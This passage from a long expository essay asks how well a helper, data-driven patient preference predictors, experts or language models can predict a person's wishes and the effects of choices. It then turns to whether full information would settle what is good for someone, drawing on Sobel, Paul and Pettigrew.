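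So Mill's view is strongest for moods and worries, and much weaker for what a person will manage to do. Predicting how someone's life will go in a new city requires judging both.

### Predictors built from data

If a crude rule can predict a patient's wishes as accurately as his family can, a better rule might be more accurate than they are. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea in 2014 into a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would use a patient's age, religion, education and other characteristics to estimate what he wants. It would learn from large surveys how these characteristics relate to people's preferences.

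The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents what its developers call the first proof of concept based on machine learning. They trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, one used information likely to be in a hospital record, and one added the person's other preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the person's partner, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. In Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey, 63% wanted resuscitation, so always guessing yes would have been only a little less accurate than the models.

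Language models can make predictions from more personal material. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, describes a test with 50 simulated patients based on real people's choices about cancer care. Each simulated patient answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in survival, cost and side effects on daily life. GPT-4 was given some of a patient's answers and predicted the rest. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports 70.5% accuracy in a similar test, about the same as human surrogates. In one of her experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

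A model can achieve such results without knowing much about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models estimate people's personality traits from text they had written. The average error was often low, but in many cases only because the models guessed close to the population average. They were least accurate for people far from that average, though GPT-4 was the main exception, and only a partial one. A *digital twin* is a model that answers new questions as a particular person would, based on that person's earlier answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested how well twins could tell people apart by correlating their answers with the real ones across participants for each question. The correlation was weak, about the same as the one between height and intelligence. An earlier study had found a much higher figure by correlating across questions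 for each participant. A model that knew only what people generally prefer, such as chocolate to root canals, could score well on that measure.

More personal information does improve predictions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes how Park and colleagues built twins from interviews, then divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency when he answered the same questions two weeks later. This is a fairer standard than the one in the surrogate studies, because it accounts for how much a person's own answers change. On a large social survey, the twins scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for models that had only demographic facts. In economic games, the twins scored 0.66.

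How much a model gains from examples also depends on the method. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a transplant, and their predictions of that person's other decisions barely improved. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples got 82% right in one version of the task and 76% in another. So the examples contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. Newer models than those tested may well do better.

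*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek et al., 2025) reports a study in which 15 people trained an AI agent to be their proxy for decisions about future care, with 86.7% agreement between the participants and the agent. With so few participants, the result is better evidence of how people receive such a tool than of how accurate it would be for a patient in a coma.

### Predicting a wish and respecting it

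*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep her alive, and she left no instructions. The paper proposes a predictor trained on the patient's own writing, such as emails, so that it would reflect her values and not just those of people with similar characteristics.

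*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if the patient's writings make her wishes clear, her family can read them without such a tool, and if they don't, the model has nothing personal to work from. This leaves out the possibility that ten thousand messages contain many faint signs of what she cared about, none of them decisive. A model could add these up more reliably than a grieving husband could. The kidney study found roughly this sort of signal in 20 decisions, but nobody has yet shown that one exists in people's emails.

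Another objection applies even to a perfect predictor. A speaker at a conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) argued that autonomy is valuable both because it lets people satisfy their preferences and because it lets them live with integrity, by sorting through those preferences for themselves. Other critics say that respecting a patient means understanding her reasons and applying them to her situation, not just naming the option she would have picked. Defenders can answer that the patient is unconscious and someone will have to decide for her. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that medicine often has no single best option, because the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks. If so, a more accurate guess at her wishes seems better than a less accurate one, even if it is not as good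 as her choosing for herself.

That answer works much less well for Ana's brother, who is awake and has until Friday to decide. Her guess at what he would decide can't replace his own decision when he is able to make it.

Not all families want the decision to follow the patient's wishes. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had gone by what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have wanted. A common view was that the surrogate should have the last word. Surrogates who go by what is best for the patient may fail the accuracy tests even if they know what the patient would want.

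### What would remain if he told her everything

If Ana's brother answered all her questions truthfully and in detail, she would know most of what he knows about his own wishes. This part of Mill's gap is missing information, and people can close it by talking about the right things. Neither of them would know what it is like to live in the new city, but both could learn more by asking someone who lives there.

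She could still go wrong in ways that he wouldn't. She might let her own dislike of moving affect how she interprets his answers, as surrogates do with their own wishes, or be slower to notice when her help was no longer useful. More facts won't necessarily correct these faults, because they lie in how she uses what she knows. He has similar faults, such as trusting his plans too much, and she is more reliable than he is on those. Since they could compare their forecasts, it would be odd for either of them to rely on only one.

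They might also agree on every fact and still disagree about whether his attachment to his old friends is something he values or something holding him back. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no record of his behaviour can settle this. He has no private evidence that would settle it either, since he has already described his feelings to her. But he has the standing to decide which of his wishes to act on, and Ana wouldn't acquire it by forecasting better than he does. Ignoring this would be presumptuous, and it could also make her forecast wrong, because his year may go differently if she pushes him into moving than if he chooses to go.

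## Predicting what an action will change in a person's life

Suppose Ana predicts that her brother will be content if he moves to a new city, and a year after moving he is. Her prediction was right, but the move may not have done him any good, because he might have been just as content at home. She predicted an *outcome*, how his life would go after the move. To decide whether to encourage him to move, she needed to predict an *effect*, the difference moving would make to his life compared with staying.

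Someone can predict outcomes very well without knowing how an action affects anyone. Suppose people's contentment where they live now has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the effect of moving varies independently with a standard deviation of 5. A forecaster who knows exactly how content everyone is now, but not how moving would affect any of them, can still predict their contentment after a move with a correlation of 20/√(20² + 5²), or 0.97. Her predictions are accurate because people who are more content than others before a move mostly still are afterward, but she can't tell who would benefit from moving.

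This also limits what Ana can learn from the three people who took jobs at the same company. They can describe their lives there, but none of them knows how the same years would have gone at home. Comparing people who moved with people who stayed doesn't solve the problem either. If bolder people are more likely to move, the comparison mixes up the effect of moving with the effect of being bold.

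### What a randomized trial shows

No one can observe the same person under both courses of action. Researchers, including Kallus (2022) in *What's the Harm?*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. They can get around it when estimating average effects. Suppose 2,000 people apply to a charity for help with moving to a new job, and it can afford to help half of them.

1. The charity draws lots to decide who gets help.
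2. Because the lots ignore everything about the applicants, the two halves will be roughly alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure.
3. A year later, the average score of those who got help estimates how all 2,000 would have fared with it. The average of the others estimates how all 2,000 would have fared without it.
4. The difference between the two averages estimates the average effect, and the estimate gets more precise as more people take part.

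The third step assumes that helping one applicant doesn't change how another one fares. Even if that is true, nothing in the procedure matches a person's score with help to the same person's score without it. Suppose there are five types of applicant, all equally common:

| Type of applicant | Without help | With help, if everyone gains 10 | With help, if most gain 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 60 |
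| B | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| E | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | 70 |

In the last column, type E loses 30 points. But the last two columns contain the same five scores, so the trial would give the same results in both cases, no matter how many people took part.

If the charity can't tell the types apart, it has the same reason to offer help in both cases, because the average gain is 10 in each. The difference matters if the charity could learn more about the applicants. When everyone gains 10, learning more about them wouldn't improve the decision. When type E loses 30, recognising type E applicants and not helping them would raise the average gain across all applicants from 10 to 16.

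For outcomes that either happen or don't, Kallus works out how much a trial reveals about the share of people harmed. Let p₀ be the proportion who do well without the treatment and p₁ the proportion who do well with it. The share harmed, meaning those who would do well only without the treatment, lies between

max(p₀ − p₁, 0) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Job training shows how wide this range can be. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* describes a review of 56 randomized American studies, in which offering someone a training place raised employment by two to three percentage points on average. Suppose employment rose from 60% to 63%. The offer might have got 3% of people into work and harmed nobody, or got 40% into work and kept 37% out of it. Both accounts fit the employment figures. Hardly anyone would believe the second, but that is because of what people know about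 training courses.

Researchers disagree about whether this hidden share is the right thing to worry about. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) contrasts two definitions of harm. Under the interventionist definition, a treatment is harmful if more people in some recognisable group are expected to die with it than without it. Under the counterfactual definition, a treatment is harmful if some individuals would die because of it, even if nobody can identify them and the treatment saves many more people. The interventionist definition is closer to what a doctor needs when choosing a treatment today, because she can only act on differences between patients that she can recognise. The counterfactual definition gives her a reason to keep looking for such differences.

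### What subgroups add

Researchers look for differences in who is helped or harmed by recording facts about people before the trial and estimating the effect separately for each group. Suppose half of the charity's applicants saw friends most weeks. Among them, 80% would be content after a year without help and 60% with it. Among the rest, help raises the figure from 30% to 60%. Overall, contentment rises from 55% to 60%, and those two figures alone would allow the share harmed to be anywhere from 0 to 40%. The subgroup figures narrow that range to between 10% and 35%, so helping everybody would harm at least one applicant in ten. If the charity helped only the less sociable half, 70% of all applicants would be content.

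Kallus applied this method to an experiment with unemployed people in France, some of whom received job counselling from public or private providers. Replacing private counselling with public counselling would have slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. When he used no facts about the job seekers, it remained possible that the change would harm nobody. When he included these facts, the smallest possible share harmed was above zero, even allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been better off with private counselling. He couldn't identify them, but suggests looking first at people whose characteristics predict a negative average effect.

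*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that dividing people into four groups is enough to estimate the share harmed as closely as the recorded facts allow, but researchers first have to work out who belongs in each group.

Subgroup estimates are much less precise than the overall result. If a trial is split into two equal halves, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many people. Testing many traits also produces false leads. If researchers test 20 unrelated traits that make no difference, using the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. Like the average for the whole trial, a subgroup's average may combine people who gain with people who lose.

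### Trials on one person

Sometimes a person can be his own comparison. Suppose Ana's brother wonders whether evening coffee shortens his sleep. For 40 nights he tosses a coin to decide whether to drink it and records how long he sleeps. If his sleep normally varies with a standard deviation of an hour and he has 20 nights with coffee and 20 without, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 19 minutes. The experiment would probably detect a true loss of an hour, but not a loss of ten minutes.

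Doctors call this an *N-of-1 trial*. It works if the effect appears quickly and wears off before the next round, and if the person's condition is otherwise fairly steady. He also shouldn't know which treatment he is getting, because his expectations may affect the result. A friend could swap in decaffeinated coffee without telling him. He can then learn how coffee usually affects him, which he couldn't learn for certain from trials on other people, though he still can't find out how he would have slept last Tuesday without it.

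Ana could study her phone calls in the same way. If she calls whenever her brother sounds low, he will often sound better the next time whether or not the call helped, because low moods tend to pass. She could instead toss a coin each Sunday to decide whether to call, though he might reasonably object if he found out. The move can't be tested this way. He could spend two weeks in the new city to see what the flat and the commute are like, but loneliness might take months to develop, and moving back wouldn't undo the experience of having left.

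### How well experts foresee effects

Often nobody has run a trial, so people have to guess what it would show. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of 15 versions of an online experiment in which people worked at a simple task. Each version had about 550 participants and motivated them in a different way, for instance with money or comparisons with their peers. The experts first saw the results of three other versions, which gave them an idea of how strongly people respond to pay.

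The experts' average forecast correlated 0.77 with the results and was off by 5% of the average score. Individual experts were off by 8%, and the average forecast beat 96% of them. A typical person's ranking of the treatments correlated about 0.4 with the true ranking, which means putting two treatments in the right order roughly 63% of the time. The experts' averaged ranking correlated 0.83, which means getting the order right about four times in five. Averaging as few as five forecasts helped a lot, because individual errors partly cancelled out.

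Experts who were more senior, more cited or had written about the topic were no more accurate than the other experts. Undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors about how much effort people would put in, but they ranked the treatments as well as the experts did. The online workers' averaged ranking correlated 0.95 with the actual results. People predicting their own feelings are also better at comparing them than at estimating how strong each will be.

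Forecasters did far worse with attempts to get people to exercise. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested dozens of four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes produced a statistically significant increase in weekly visits, and only 8% had a measurable effect after they ended. The best one offered tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. The study found no robust correlation between forecasts and results, and the forecasts were 9.1 times too optimistic, according to *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into The Cynicism Trap* (Shaywitz, 2022). *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared the forecasts of 90 practitioners with a model in which no programme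 has any effect, and the practitioners did no better.

However, the gym study was a hard test of ranking. Collins notes in *Megastudy scepticism* that the significant effects ranged from 0.14 to 0.40 extra visits a week, compared with an average of 1.48 visits in the control group. Chance can easily change the order when differences are this small, and *Social experiments and the often-neglected role of theory* (2023) points out that they can be hard to detect even in a large study. If sampling error varied as much as the true effects did, a perfect forecaster's predictions would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured results. Sampling error doesn't explain the optimism, though, and a company that relied on these forecasts would have spent money on programmes that did very little.

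*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive. Expertise in the field made no difference to accuracy, and more confident people were less accurate.

Experts may also stay optimistic about a programme after learning that it hasn't worked. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports that forecasters hardly changed their predictions for the full trial after researchers told them that a pilot of the programme had found no effect. Self-described experts on the subject were especially resistant to changing theirs. The forecasters relied on their idea of how the programme should work and gave too little weight to the pilot's result.

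### Forecasts by language models

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments, which vary what people read and measure how their answers change. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would answer in each condition, and the differences between conditions served as predictions of 476 effects. These predictions correlated 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

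A model might predict an experiment's results by remembering them, so Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on studies that weren't public when its training data ended. The 2026 version of their paper, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, reports that the correlations between predicted and actual effects remained high for these studies. GPT-4 overestimated the size of effects, as people do. Its correlations were lower across 15 megastudies, which are very large studies that test many treatments at once, but it still did about as well as groups of experts.

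People's survey answers just after reading something may differ from what they do in ordinary life. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested models on 276 experiments in real settings and found 78% accuracy, with lower accuracy on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data, and 78% may overstate how well the models predict.

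The best safeguard against this is to use results that came out after the model was trained. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked for numerical predictions. She excluded studies whose findings had appeared anywhere before the model's cutoff date, blocked internet access, and asked the models to report any result they remembered. The models remembered some results from the excluded studies but none from the studies she kept.

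The newest model she tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 predictions about 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, so an effect of 0.1 is a tenth of the usual spread between people. She compared the model with two simple rules:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
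| No effect | 0.040 |

The figure for "no effect" means that the typical reported effect was about √0.040, or 0.20 standard deviations. The model's typical error was √0.021, or about 0.15. Some of that error is sampling noise in the trials, and removing it where possible lowers the error to 0.12. The model's predictions of average effects are therefore somewhat useful, but its typical error is still more than half the size of the typical effect.

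Leaked results probably don't explain this. Each model in Vivalt's study still predicted more accurately than the average effect in the other papers did, even after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the model had predicted best. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges that should contain the true result 80% of the time contained it 75% to 83% of the time. But a few papers produced very large errors, and she could use only studies with detailed plans and clearly reported results, which may be easier to predict.

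Vivalt had earlier collected 635 evaluations of development policies such as cash transfers. Predicting each study's result from other studies of the same policy and outcome gave a median error of 0.093 standard deviations, which shows that an average effect measured in one place can be a rough guide to the next. GPT-6 Astra's median error on the new papers was 0.053, but the two sets of studies differ, so this doesn't prove that the model is better than a review of past trials.

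Language models seem to be worse at predicting when an effect will differ than at predicting the overall effect. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. If moving suits people with few friends but hurts people with many, Ana needs to know about that interaction.

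More training on past experiments might help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than the same model without this training. But even perfect predictions of the spread under each condition would leave a forecaster in the charity's position, knowing every score in the table but not whether type E gains 10 or loses 30.

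### Predictions for new patients

Medical researchers have trained many models to predict how individual patients will respond to treatment. Chekroud and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested such models on several trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The models predicted patients' outcomes very accurately within the trial they were developed on but no better than chance in other trials, even when they were trained on several trials together.

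A model with many inputs can fit chance patterns in one trial that don't recur in the next. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) found that this was at least part of why predictions failed for new patients. A model trained on 384 people, with 33 informative facts about each, made predictions that carried over to new patients. Adding many uninformative facts ruined the predictions, even when the model was trained on 1,414 people.

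*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) reports some success across two sets of patients, 594 with established schizophrenia and 323 in their first episode of psychosis. Models trained on one set predicted the severity of symptoms in the other with a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5. They identified which patients would recover from most of their symptoms with a balanced accuracy of about 65%, where guessing gives 50%. So the failure that Chekroud and colleagues found isn't universal, but success within one trial is poor evidence that a model will work elsewhere.

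Even the successful models predict outcomes rather than a drug's effect on them. A patient who is nearly well after three months on a drug might have recovered without it, and one who is still very ill might have been worse without it. To choose between drugs, a doctor needs to know how the same patient would do on each. Models trained on trials that assigned the drugs at random could estimate each drug's effect for patients of that kind, but they too would need testing on patients from another trial.

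### From an average to one person

Trials measure the average advantage of acting, which is m in the model of Ana's choices. Experts or language models can often guess it reasonably well if someone corrects for their optimism. But a helper who knows only m would predict the same effect for everyone, so she would do no better than a fixed rule.

Someone predicting how an action will affect a person can be more accurate if she knows what kind of person it is. Her accuracy, r, is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects. If the facts she has about people account for 9% of the variation in an action's effect, the best forecast from those facts has r = 0.3. If they account for half of it, r is 0.71. Researchers can estimate how much the effect differs between groups, but usually not how much it differs within them, so they can seldom calculate r for an action that people take only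 once. They can calculate it more easily for something like drinking coffee in the evening, which many people could each test repeatedly on themselves.

Ana can't get the number from her own record either. She may remember a friend who took her advice and did well, but she never saw how that friend would have done without taking it. The correlations between predicted and actual feelings aren't a substitute, because they measure how well people foresee outcomes, not how well they foresee what an action changes. She should probably start with how such moves turn out on average, preferably compared with similar people who wanted to move but couldn't. She can then adjust for what is unusual about her brother, such as how much of his week he spends with friends, and adjust less where she has only a hunch that it matters.

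## Whether complete knowledge would settle what is good for a person

Suppose a predictor with complete knowledge showed Ana her brother's future with and without the move, including his salary, his friendships, his mood every Sunday evening and what he will think of his life at seventy. She would have facts that no trial could give her, but she might still not know which future is better for him.

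On a desire theory of well-being, for instance, what is good for him depends on what he wants, and he may want different things in each future. Desire theorists have a well-developed answer to this problem, and if it works, she could determine what is good for him from the facts alone.

### What he would want if he knew everything

A person's actual desires can be a poor guide to his good. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. On the *full-information account*, what is good for a person is what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts about his options, including what each would be like to live through. Henry Sidgwick described such knowledge in the nineteenth century as "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", and Richard Brandt and Peter Railton later developed the idea.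 Sidgwick himself had doubts about the account. As Sobel (1997) explains, he thought a person's good depends on which desires are in harmony with reason, and that information alone might not be enough.

Railton refined this idea by asking what a fully informed person would want his actual self to want. A fully informed brother wouldn't want to spend two weeks in the new city finding out what it is like, because he would already know, but he might well want his uninformed self to go.

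David Enoch objects that the account has no good reason to correct people's desires. We put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if a person's desires make things good for him, there is no independent truth for better-informed desires to get closer to. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the purpose of the information is to give the person an accurate picture of his options. A woman may long to marry her school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Similarly, Ana's brother may want to live in the city his new employer's brochure describes, when the real city is different.

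If the account is right, asking what is good for him is asking what he would want under certain conditions. A predictor with complete knowledge could answer that if the informed brother would have a definite preference.

### Whether one person could compare both lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had called this approach unworkable. In one of his examples, you would have to experience all your possible first kisses to know what each would be like, but after one of them you could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody. Similarly, a man who knows from experience what living in the new city is like can't also know what it is like never to have left home.

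Sobel considers a way around this, in which the brother lives one life, forgets it, lives the other, and then regains his memories of both. But suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, especially if his outlook has changed in between, so he might still misjudge it. The procedure might also drive him mad. Or, having known much better lives, he might decide that his ordinary self would be better off dead, much as someone with a brain injury might despair because he compares his life with the one he had before. Even if he stays sane and fair, the informed brother may give different advice at thirty than at sixty.

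Connie Rosati raised two more objections, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. One is that a person's fully informed self may care about things that the person doesn't. To grasp how much it hurts your friends when you freely point out their faults, your informed self has to feel for them. If you lack that empathy, its advice may not move you, and Rosati thinks that a person's good must connect with what they care about. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) answers a related charge, that the account ties people to their present motives and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts ideals among a person's motives, so if Ana's brother wishes he were more adventurous, his informed self can take that into account.

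Rosati's other objection is harder to answer. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity changes your tastes, unlike choosing between flavours of ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that he had no personality of his own to make him prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments would not apply to a more modest account, on which the person knows everything he is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of this debate by the writer gwern, collects other replies. Stephen Campbell would compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can assess a life from facts about it, without taking the viewpoint of the person living it.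 Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible available. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* answers more recent critics from economics and the philosophy of science.

The post co-written by crazy88 suggests a parliament in which many versions of the person, each informed along a different path, vote and trade until they reach a decision. The post offers this as a way for an AI system to learn roughly what someone values, not as a definition of what is good for them. A parliament would produce a single answer, but that answer could depend on which versions are included.

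Ana has an easier task than Sobel's adviser because she has only two lives to compare. Her brother doesn't need to take in both of them, since the predictor can tell her what any version of him would say. If every version recommends the same city, she has her answer. If the version shaped by home recommends home and the version shaped by the new city recommends the new city, she knows everything about both recommendations but lacks a reason to follow one over the other. A reader of gwern's survey concludes that two such lives are incomparable, and thinks an account of well-being can admit this and still be a good one, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some heads unclassified.

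### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people face this problem in some of their most important decisions. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes her definitions. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone something she couldn't have learned without that kind of experience. It is *personally transformative* if it substantially revises her core preferences or changes how she experiences being herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both.

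Paul argues that people can't make such choices in the standard way, by estimating how much they will value each outcome and weighing it by its probability, because before the experience they don't know what it will be like or what they will care about afterwards. Complete knowledge would remove much of this difficulty, because the predictor could tell Ana's brother exactly how he would come to rate his life in the new city. But that knowledge wouldn't settle whether he should choose by the values he has now or those he would acquire.

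Paul's own solution is that people can choose an experience partly for what it reveals. She says that even choices which bring hardship are "not without revelation", in a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*. The brother might move because he wants to find out who he would become. This reason is much less useful to Ana, because Paul connects the value of revelation with living through the effects of one's own choices, and the brother would have less of that if Ana had pushed him into going.

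A new job in another city will usually change a person less than becoming a parent, Paul's best-known example, but people still tend to take on values that suit their jobs and friends. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She slightly prefers conformity to making her own decisions. With her present values she would find police work frustrating, but if she joined the police she would probably come to value conformity more, and then the work would suit her.

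### Weighing present and future values

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group whose members are his past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of them all, using his present beliefs about the facts but an average of everyone's values. If the facts are certain, the rule is

value of a life = Σ weight of each self × that self's rating of the life

where the weights add up to 1, and the selves are those the person would have if he lived that life.

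Suppose that, with both futures in full view, the brother and his later selves would rate them as follows:

| | Life at home | Life in the new city |
|---|---|---|
| Brother now | 60 | 50 |
| Brother later, if he stays | 60 | 45 |
| Brother later, if he moves | 40 | 75 |

The brother who stays prefers staying, and the brother who moves prefers moving. If the later self has weight w and the present self has weight 1 − w, staying is worth 60 whatever w is, and moving is worth 50(1 − w) + 75w, or 50 + 25w. Although Ana has nothing left to discover about either future, which one is better still depends on w. Moving is better if w is above 0.4, and staying is better if it is below.

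Past values can also change the answer. Suppose that at twenty he dreamed of leaving, and would have rated staying 30 and moving 70. With weights of 0.8 on his present self and 0.2 on his later self, staying scores higher, 60 to 55. With weights of 0.6 on his present self and 0.2 each on his later and twenty-year-old selves, moving scores higher, 59 to 54.

Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, Pettigrew suggests that a self should have more weight if it is closely connected with the present one, for instance by shared memories, similar values, or sacrifices that one made and the other benefited from. This favours staying, because the brother who moves will have changed more. If his later self has a weight of 0.3 after moving, the move is worth only 57.5. But somebody could reasonably reply that his values should count for more in the new city, because he is the one who has to live there,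 and no fact about the two futures settles this disagreement.

The averages also assume that every self uses the same scale. If the move had merely made the brother more enthusiastic about everything, his 75 after moving might be equivalent to 60 on his current scale. Moving would then be worth 50 + 10w, which never exceeds 60. Pettigrew discusses several ways to compare the scales, and Ana would also have to choose one.

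### Approval that the helper produced

Suppose Ana urges him to go, he goes, and a year later he thanks her. If she had kept quiet, he would have stayed and been glad of that too. His thanks are sincere, but they don't show that she chose the better future for him.

In a starker case from Pettigrew, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will love that particular child so much that she will be glad she didn't wait. Pettigrew thinks she should wait, because she would be just as glad of the child she had later, and she now strongly prefers to have a child without the risk.

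He shows that regret can mislead as well. In his example, one pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. You can either take the first pill and eat sorbet, or take the second and eat chocolate ice cream. Only the first option will leave you wishing you had the other dessert, but it is obviously better because you will love what you eat. The choice should depend on how much you will like what you get, not on how you will then compare it with what you passed up.

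Later approval is evidence of benefit only to the extent that people are more likely to approve when an action has helped them. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of such moves are good for people by whatever standard Ana accepts. Of those who benefit, 95% are glad they moved, but so are 80% of those who don't benefit, because their values have adjusted to the new life. The brother's gratitude then raises the probability that the move was good for him only from 50% to 54%. A complaint would lower it to 20%, so Ana should pay more attention to complaints than to thanks. She could also ask him before he decides what would count as a good year, and check a year later whether he has had one. The move then can't change the standard, but the standard reflects only the values he held before moving.

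Governments have the same difficulty. One test of a law or policy is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test gives no definite answer for transformative choices, since people might be happy with their choices either way. They think directly assessing people's welfare might resolve some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the goods involved can be compared. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, raise a similar concern about people who use evidence and reason to try to do the most good they can. Rational planning, whether for one person or for many, is harder if an action changes what people care about in ways nobody fully anticipates.

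### Where the standards agree

Most choices don't change people this much. Cass Sunstein's *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) finds the "as judged by themselves" test fairly straightforward to apply in most real cases, such as rules that protect people from unsafe food or workplaces. A commenter on gwern's survey imagines two people who each live for one day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Alice's life is plainly better, even if other pairs of lives have no ranking.

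Under Pettigrew's rule, the weights don't affect which life scores higher in such cases. Suppose Ana can get her brother treatment for an illness that causes severe pain. With the treatment, he would rate his life at 60 both now and later. Without it, he would rate his life at 10 now and at 25 later, because he would partly adapt. Whatever the weights, the treated life scores 60 and the untreated life scores at most 25. One life scores higher than another under every set of weights if its lowest rating is above the other's highest.

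The theories of well-being also agree that severe pain and early death are usually bad for a person. Severe pain feels terrible, nearly everyone wants to avoid it, and it keeps people from their friends and work. An early death deprives a person of the pleasures, plans and friendships he would otherwise have had. But a marathon runner accepts pain for the sake of something else, and a patient who can expect only suffering may not want to live longer. The theories can also disagree about what a person should give up to avoid a danger, for instance if making a workplace safer would eliminate his job. Even when they agree that less pain would be better, Ana still has to predict whether the treatment will work.

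Her brother's choice could fall in either group, depending on what the predictor showed Ana. If the new company failed and he spent years lonely and in debt, he might rate that life at 35 now and 30 later, and staying would be better under any weights. If the ratings were those in the table, and Ana thought any weight from 0.2 to 0.6 on his later self was reasonable, moving would be worth between 55 and 65 and staying would be worth 60. If the employer then offered him something worth 2 more points, moving would be worth between 57 and 67, and the ranking would still be open. The two options therefore aren't tied, because even a small bonus would break a tie.

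In that case neither city has a true advantage for Ana to predict, so learning more can't make her forecast more accurate. Sunstein suggests in his lecture *Freedom* (2018) that some people would be happy or well off with two or more different outcomes, and his examples include jobs and cities. If her brother is one of them, Ana can stop trying to work out which city is better and help him settle in the one he picks.

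## What would still limit a predictor who knew everything else

The predictor who showed Ana both of her brother's futures is an old idea. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle. He claimed that it could predict everything that will ever happen, provided the universe is deterministic, meaning that its present state and the laws fix its whole future. Several people have since argued that no such predictor is possible. But even if nobody could forecast her brother's life exactly, a predictor might still be able to tell Ana whether one action would be better for him than another, which is all she is asking.

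### Chance

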